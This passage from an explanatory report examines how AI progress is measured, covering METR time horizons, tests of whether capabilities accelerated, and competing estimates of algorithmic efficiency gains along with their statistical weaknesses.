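The most capable models are the hardest to measure. The January set has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR measured the human time for only five of them and estimated the rest. On the old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR as saying it had too few long tasks to set a reliable upper limit. A commenter there noted the model had completed a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours.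 Longer tasks should be harder, so a handful of unusual tasks may be affecting the result.

Running each task six times doesn't solve this. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Repeating those tasks adds almost no information, so only more tasks would help.

Small decisions in the analysis matter more as the tasks become too easy for the models. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the penalty it uses when fitting the curves. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The effect on the trend is modest. If the reduction grew steadily from zero in early 2024 to 20% in late 2025, the doubling time would rise from 89 days to about 92.

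In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its log and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. That was still the latest entry in August, so time horizons can't yet show whether the pace of 2024 and 2025 continued.

### Real acceleration or artefact

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the acceleration is real. It covers the ECI, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process.

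On the first three measures, progress had clearly sped up. The data were best fit by separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast. Other upward-bending curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise rate. More frequent releases could have made progress look faster, so it also tried filling in the days between records with a straight line, and its conclusions held.

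Ho and colleagues' capability scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, so the two are partly measuring the same thing. Both accelerated in 2024, but their agreement is weaker evidence of a real speed-up than it appears. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that a shared measurement artefact may explain the acceleration in both, since the choice of benchmarks depends on what models can do at the time.

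The essay also compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't really the same gain in ability as going from 115 to 130. Whether a trend is straight or bends upward depends on the spacing of the scale. If models from four successive years score 1, 2, 3 and 4, squaring the scores gives 1, 4, 9 and 16, which keeps the ranking but turns steady progress into acceleration. The ECI's spacing comes from the assumed S-curve, and METR's trend is straight only because it uses the logarithm of task length.

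An arbitrary scale could explain a gradual bend more easily than a jump of nearly five points when reasoning models appeared. Developers are also known to have changed how they trained their models at that time. Some real acceleration in scores therefore seems more likely than a pure artefact, but its size is uncertain, and comparing METR's figures of 196 and 89 days makes it seem more certain than it is.

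It is less clear how widely the acceleration applies. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. A single straight line best fitted the results on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration there too.

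## Separating better algorithms from more compute

Models improve partly because developers train them with more compute and partly because researchers find better architectures, training methods and data. Researchers call the second part algorithmic progress and measure it by how much the compute needed to reach a given performance falls over time. If a model from 2023 matches one from 2022 with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled in a year. Published estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 2 times to about 60 times.

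### Dividing one coefficient by another

The usual method is a regression of performance on compute and date:

P = a + b·log₁₀ C + g·t + e

P is the model's performance, C its training compute, t its date in years and e the residual. The coefficient b is what a tenfold increase in compute adds to performance at a fixed date, and g is what a year adds at fixed compute. A year of better algorithms is therefore worth g/b orders of magnitude of compute, and the yearly gain in efficiency is

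10^(g/b)

Suppose that ten times the compute adds b = 10 points to a score, and each year adds g = 5 points at fixed compute. A year then raises the score as much as half an order of magnitude more compute, or 3.2 times as much. The compute needed for a given score halves every 0.301 × b/g = 0.6 years, or about 7 months.

Estimating a trend in scores requires only a date and a score for each model, but this regression also requires a compute figure, or at least the parameter count and dataset size needed to calculate one. Imputed values cannot replace these figures. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered more than 400 models for *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* but could use only about 231, because the others lacked a parameter count, a dataset size, a date or a comparable score.

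### Newer models are also larger

The central difficulty is that date and compute rise together. If most new models are large and most old ones small, few pairs of models differ in only one respect. The standard error of each coefficient is then larger than it would be for unrelated dates and compute, by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between date and log compute. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 2.3, so 100 models give as much information about each coefficient as 19 models would if date and compute were unrelated.

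The standard errors would grow most for models at the frontier. The r² in the formula is the R² of the compute trend, which Sevilla and colleagues reported for several groups of models. For their 79 models from 2016 to 2022, R² was 0.33, so the standard errors would grow by a factor of only 1.2. For the record-setting models since 2016, excluding the two Go programs, R² was 0.93, so the factor would be 3.8.

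The errors in the two coefficients also go in opposite directions, which makes their ratio especially unstable. In the example above, if compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year, scores rise by 0.6 × 10 + 5 = 11 points a year. The data may determine that total well and still fit several ways of splitting it:

| Points from ten times the compute | Points from one year at fixed compute | Yearly gain in efficiency |
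|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.8 | 9.4 times |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 times |
| 13 | 3.2 | 1.8 times |

Random errors in the compute figures barely affect a trend in compute itself, but they bias the estimate of algorithmic progress. Suppose the models cover about ten years, compute grows by 0.6 OOM a year, the correlation between date and log compute is 0.9, and each compute estimate has the factor-of-3 interval of Epoch AI's "Confident" grade. The errors weaken the measured link between compute and performance, which lowers the compute coefficient b by about 10%. The date coefficient rises to compensate, and a true algorithmic gain of 3.2 times a year is estimated as 4.2.

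### Two studies of image recognition

Thompson and colleagues first fitted a model that left out the date. They assumed that the compute needed grows as a power of performance, defined as the inverse of the error rate, and fitted a straight line on logarithmic axes. For ImageNet, the slope was −0.11, so compute rises with the 9th power of performance. Compute explained 43% of the variance.

| Task and measure of compute | Power | Compute needed to double performance |
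|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, operations per pass | 9 (95% interval 7 to 13.9) | 512 times (128 to 15,000) |
| ImageNet, hardware burden | about 14 | about 16,000 times |
| Question answering, hardware burden | 7.7 | about 200 times |
| Object detection, named entities and translation, hardware burden | about 50 | about 10¹⁵ times |

The estimate in the last row is much less certain than it looks, because a power of 50 corresponds to a slope of only 0.02. If the slope were 0.03, the power would be 33, and the compute needed to double performance would fall by a factor of more than 100,000. Thompson and colleagues derive from theory that the power should be at least 4, so they see room for more efficient methods.

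They then added a time trend for ImageNet, which explained another 12% of the variance without weakening the dependence on compute. By this estimate, three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or 2.2 times a year. Their measure of compute leaves out the length of training, so this isn't strictly a gain in training efficiency. They also suspected that the gain might apply mainly to models behind the cutting edge, or that finding better algorithms might itself require more compute.

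Erdil and Besiroglu used 124 ImageNet models and estimates of full training compute to measure training efficiency directly. Their formula for accuracy multiplies two S-curves, one for compute and one for data, because a shortage of either can limit a model. Each curve has its own time trend. In the compute curve, the date coefficient is 0.159 and the compute coefficient is 0.154. They averaged over resamples of the data and found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This means efficiency grew by a factor of 2.5 per year, with an interval of 1.4 to 10.

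Erdil and Besiroglu also express the result as growth in effective compute of 101% a year. Because they used natural logarithms, this is a continuous rate, equivalent to multiplying effective compute by 2.7 each year rather than doubling it. The corresponding rate for data is 38%, with an interval from −47% to 134%, so the sample could not show whether algorithms had come to use data more efficiently.

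The sample was barely large enough for a formula with this many parameters. Several very different sets of parameter values fitted the data almost equally well, and in 2% to 5% of resamples the software returned a different set. Erdil and Besiroglu had to penalize extreme values to get stable results. They also assumed a constant rate of progress, because most of their models were recent and they could not estimate a separate rate for each year.

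Hernandez and Brown had found slower progress by retraining 15 image models. The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or by half every 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu think the low target partly explains the difference, since early models could reach an easy target with a little more compute but might need enormous amounts to reach a hard one. Their own fit gives these halving times:

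| Target accuracy on ImageNet | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The target accuracy matters a lot near the top of the range, but at AlexNet's accuracy of about 63%, the fit still gives a halving time of less than 8 months. The easy target therefore explains little of the gap. A simpler explanation is that 16 months lies well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months.

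### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to three text datasets, WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank, which researchers had used for long enough to compare old and new models. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. They took most scores from about 200 papers and tested 25 models themselves.

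They started from the Chinchilla formula for the loss and let both terms shrink with time:

L = (A / N^α) × e^(−α′t) + (B / D^β) × e^(−β′t)

N and D are parameters and training tokens, as before, and t is the time in years. The constants α′ and β′ measure how fast better methods reduce the part of the loss due to a small model and the part due to too little data. A year of progress has the same effect as multiplying the parameters by e^(α′/α) and the data by e^(β′/β). The two doubling times are

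T_N = (α / α′) × ln 2 and T_D = (β / β′) × ln 2

Compute is proportional to N × D, so the doubling time for compute efficiency, T_C, is given by 1/T_C = 1/T_N + 1/T_D. For example, if parameter efficiency doubled every 24 months and data efficiency every 12, compute efficiency would double every 8 months.

The result was 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3, or a gain of 2.7 times a year (1.8 to 6.3). The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and picked one that was nearly the best at predicting models left out of the fit. Pooling the ten best versions gave 7.8 months, with an interval of 1.5 to 17.6. The 1.5-month end of that interval is a gain of 256 times a year, compared with at most 6.3 in the interval for the preferred version alone, so the choice of formula added a lot of uncertainty.

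Sample size was another limit. Fitting only the non-Transformer models, roughly half the data, gave a similar central estimate of 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so this half of the data was not enough to establish any progress.

Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a total algorithmic gain of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues warn that they never observed a gain even half that large between models in their data. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, and they attribute 60–95% of the performance improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

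Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 review, gives the rate of algorithmic progress as 3 times a year and widens the 95% interval to 1.5–64 after a data update. It also reports a more basic objection from Parker Whitfill, a researcher who has made his own estimates, that the formula treats every developer as equally good at a given date. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the fit will attribute some of their skill to compute and understate algorithmic progress. It will overstate progress if developers with weaker methods use more compute to keep up. Whitfill's correction could make growth up to nine times slower on a logarithmic scale, which would reduce 3 times a year to 1.13.

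### Borrowing the slope from three model families

Because release date and compute are correlated, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimate the effect of compute separately in the Rosetta Stone paper. A family of models, such as the four sizes of Llama 2, has one training recipe and one release date, so differences in capability within the family should come from compute alone.

Their equation is

capability = k × ln(compute) + q

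where k is the effect of compute and q is the algorithmic quality of the model. They measured k within three Llama families, took the average, and used it to calculate q for all the other models with known compute. Among the most capable models at each date, q rose by 0.297 units a year on the paper's capability scale. With k at 0.168, the yearly gain is

e^(0.297 / 0.168) = about 6 times

The price of this method is that k rests on 12 models from one developer, and the families disagree:

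| Family used for k | k | Yearly gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

The often-quoted range of 1 to 50 combines the ends of these intervals. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no reason to exclude it. They did exclude distilled models, which learn partly from the output of a larger model, because the usual compute figure leaves out the larger model's compute. Including them lowered the central estimate only from 6 to 5.

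Estimating k from all the models with known compute raised it to 0.22 and lowered the yearly gain to 2.7 times, with an interval of 1.1 to 6.5. This interval is much narrower because the sample is larger, but the estimated gain is probably too low. Across all models, those with more compute also tend to have better algorithms, so compute appears more effective than it is.

As a check, they looked for models that matched an earlier model's capability with less compute. Across ten overlapping capability bands, they found yearly efficiency gains from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10. Such comparisons can mislead when the two models were released close together. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute, which would extrapolate to a yearly gain of 5¹², or about 244 million times.

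### Catching up with an earlier model

That check measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls once a developer has reached it. It doesn't measure frontier progress, which is how much algorithmic advances improve the most capable models. Catch-up can be faster because later developers know that the result is possible and can train on the leading model's output.

In MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher estimated catch-up between 2023 and 2025. MIRI is a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Scher took compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, he found the successive models that had reached it with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to those models. These are some of the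 results:

| Index level | Models on the line | Fall in compute (OOM a year) | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 11 times |
| 20 | 8 | 0.93 | 8.6 times |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 210 times |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 26 times |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 30,000 times |

The median over all levels was a factor of 16 per year. A weighted average, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, gave 57, which the title rounds to 60. The median is clearly the safer figure, because nearly a third of the weighted average comes from level 45, where six models cover less than seven months. Without that level, the average falls from 57 to 25.

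Even the median may be too high, because the record for least compute can only fall. Suppose developers make no progress, but the compute they use to reach a given capability level varies randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.5 OOM. After ten models, the lowest figure will be on average 0.77 OOM below the first. If all ten appear within a year, this will look like a sixfold gain in efficiency.

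Missing compute figures can also make the lines too steep. Scher gives the example of o1, which would have been the first model at Grok 3's level and plausibly used less compute. OpenAI has not disclosed o1's compute, so the line starts at Grok 3 instead, with a compute figure that may be too high.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, first argued that the results depended mainly on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B. Scher removed both, and the average fell only to 44 while the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that objection but still thought the method unreliable because the slopes varied so widely. He added that developers tune later models more closely to benchmarks, and that reasoning models do much of their computation after training. But he agreed that 3 times a year was too low for catch-up. Scher's overall estimate was 20 times a year, with an 80% interval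 of 2 to 200.

### Retraining old and new methods

A controlled experiment doesn't need published compute figures. The researcher trains an old and a new method on the same data, measures the compute exactly, and chooses the size of each run, so date and compute no longer rise together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) did this for language models by comparing Transformers with an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was standard before 2017.

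Researchers first changed single components of a small Transformer, such as the way it encodes word order or the rule for updating its weights. Most changes saved less than half the compute. Together, the studied improvements made the modern Transformer 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given 21.7 times. Multiplying the gains published for individual innovations could therefore overstate their joint effect.

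A total of 7.9 is far below 22,000, even after generous allowances for better data and other changes they did not test. Gundlach and colleagues explain the difference by scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the runs got larger, from 7.9 times at one level of loss to 29 times at a lower one. They fitted curves to both and extended them to 1.3e22 FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023:

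| Change | Gain at 1.3e22 FLOP | Share of total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better division of compute between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The second row is the Chinchilla result, which corrected OpenAI's earlier advice to put most of any extra compute into larger models. Its benefit also grows with scale. Together, two changes that matter more in larger runs account for 88% of the gain.

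Regressions on date and compute can seriously overstate yearly algorithmic progress when an algorithm's advantage grows with compute. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the Transformer, and developers had only trained larger ones. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM would still have grown every year. A regression that uses the same compute coefficient for every architecture can't capture that growth, so much of it would appear in the date coefficient as algorithmic progress.

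The estimated rate of algorithmic progress can depend on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at 2 times, a growth rate of zero.

The 3,360-fold total for 2012–2023 works out to 2.1 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with the 22,000-fold total from the 2024 study and find a 6.5-fold gap, but the 2024 study's total covers only 2014 to 2023. Over eleven years, the rate they quote, 2.83 times a year, would give about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be 28-fold. The yearly rates of 2.1 and 2.83 are a fairer comparison, and they differ much less.

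The calculation's weak point is that it extrapolates about five orders of magnitude (OOM) beyond the LSTM runs, which Epoch AI notes stayed below 1e17 FLOP. If the Transformer's advantage grew by 0.25 OOM for each tenfold increase in compute instead of 0.35, the estimated total gain would be about a third as large. The two changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25% in either direction, so their large share is more certain than the size of the total gain.

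Tuning could also bias the result, because an old method that looks inefficient may only be poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to train Transformers at scale but very little time doing the same for LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better LSTM settings might narrow the gap.

Experiments like these can replace the regression for a known method at a scale the researcher can afford. They are especially useful for checking whether compute has the same effect on old and new methods, as observational studies mostly assume. But outsiders can't retrain the undisclosed methods of closed developers or afford runs at the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues also left out post-training and did not test improvements in data, partly because losses on different texts are hard to compare. To study any of these, researchers still depend on published scores and whatever compute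 figures exist.

### Definitions and data behind the different rates

| Study | What the rate describes | Evidence | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues | ImageNet error at fixed compute per pass | at most 62 models | 2.2 times | none in the main text |
| Hernandez and Brown | Compute to match AlexNet | 15 retrained models | 1.7 times | none quoted here |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Compute for a given ImageNet accuracy | 124 models | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 10 |
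| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining compute for a given perplexity | about 231 models | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Quality of the most capable models | k from 12 models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| The same | Highest algorithmic quality at each date | k from 12 models | 9 times | 3 to 40 |
| The same | Quality of the most capable models | k from all models | 2.7 times | 1.1 to 6.5 |
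| MIRI | Catch-up to a given index score | 2 to 8 models per line | 16 or 57 times | 2 to 200 (80%, around 20) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Gain over an LSTM as compute grows | small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 times | none for the rate |

The Rosetta Stone paper allows a comparison of definitions on nearly the same data. Following the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones raises the rate from 6 to 9. Measuring catch-up directly gives about 10. The remaining gap to MIRI's median of 16 must come from something else, such as the different index or MIRI's inclusion of distilled models.

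Whether a study holds capability or compute fixed matters less. At fixed compute, Ho and colleagues (2025) found a median improvement of 0.4 capability units a year. Dividing this by k and exponentiating gives e^(0.4/0.168), or about an 11-fold improvement a year, close to the 10-fold improvement they found at fixed capability. The two estimates would diverge if new methods changed k, as the Transformer seems to have done. Ho and colleagues had too little data to test for this.

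Choices about data and estimation can affect the estimated rate more than the definition does. With the definition unchanged, estimating k from all models instead of three families lowers the rate from 6 to 2.7, and estimating it from Llama 3.1 alone raises it to 20. The increase from 2.7 in the 2024 study to 6 in the 2025 study is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up, especially since the later study also includes some gains from post-training.

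In its review, Epoch AI's best guess is that models become about 10 times as efficient each year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Epoch AI suspects that better data account for most of the gain, partly because the designs of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large. The two models came out almost six years apart, so at 10 times a year the later one would be about a million times as efficient.

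Some of that gain may come from how researchers count compute. DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance. Its own training run used 3% of BERT's training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30 times. But distilling it required a trained BERT, so the two runs together used 103% of BERT's compute.
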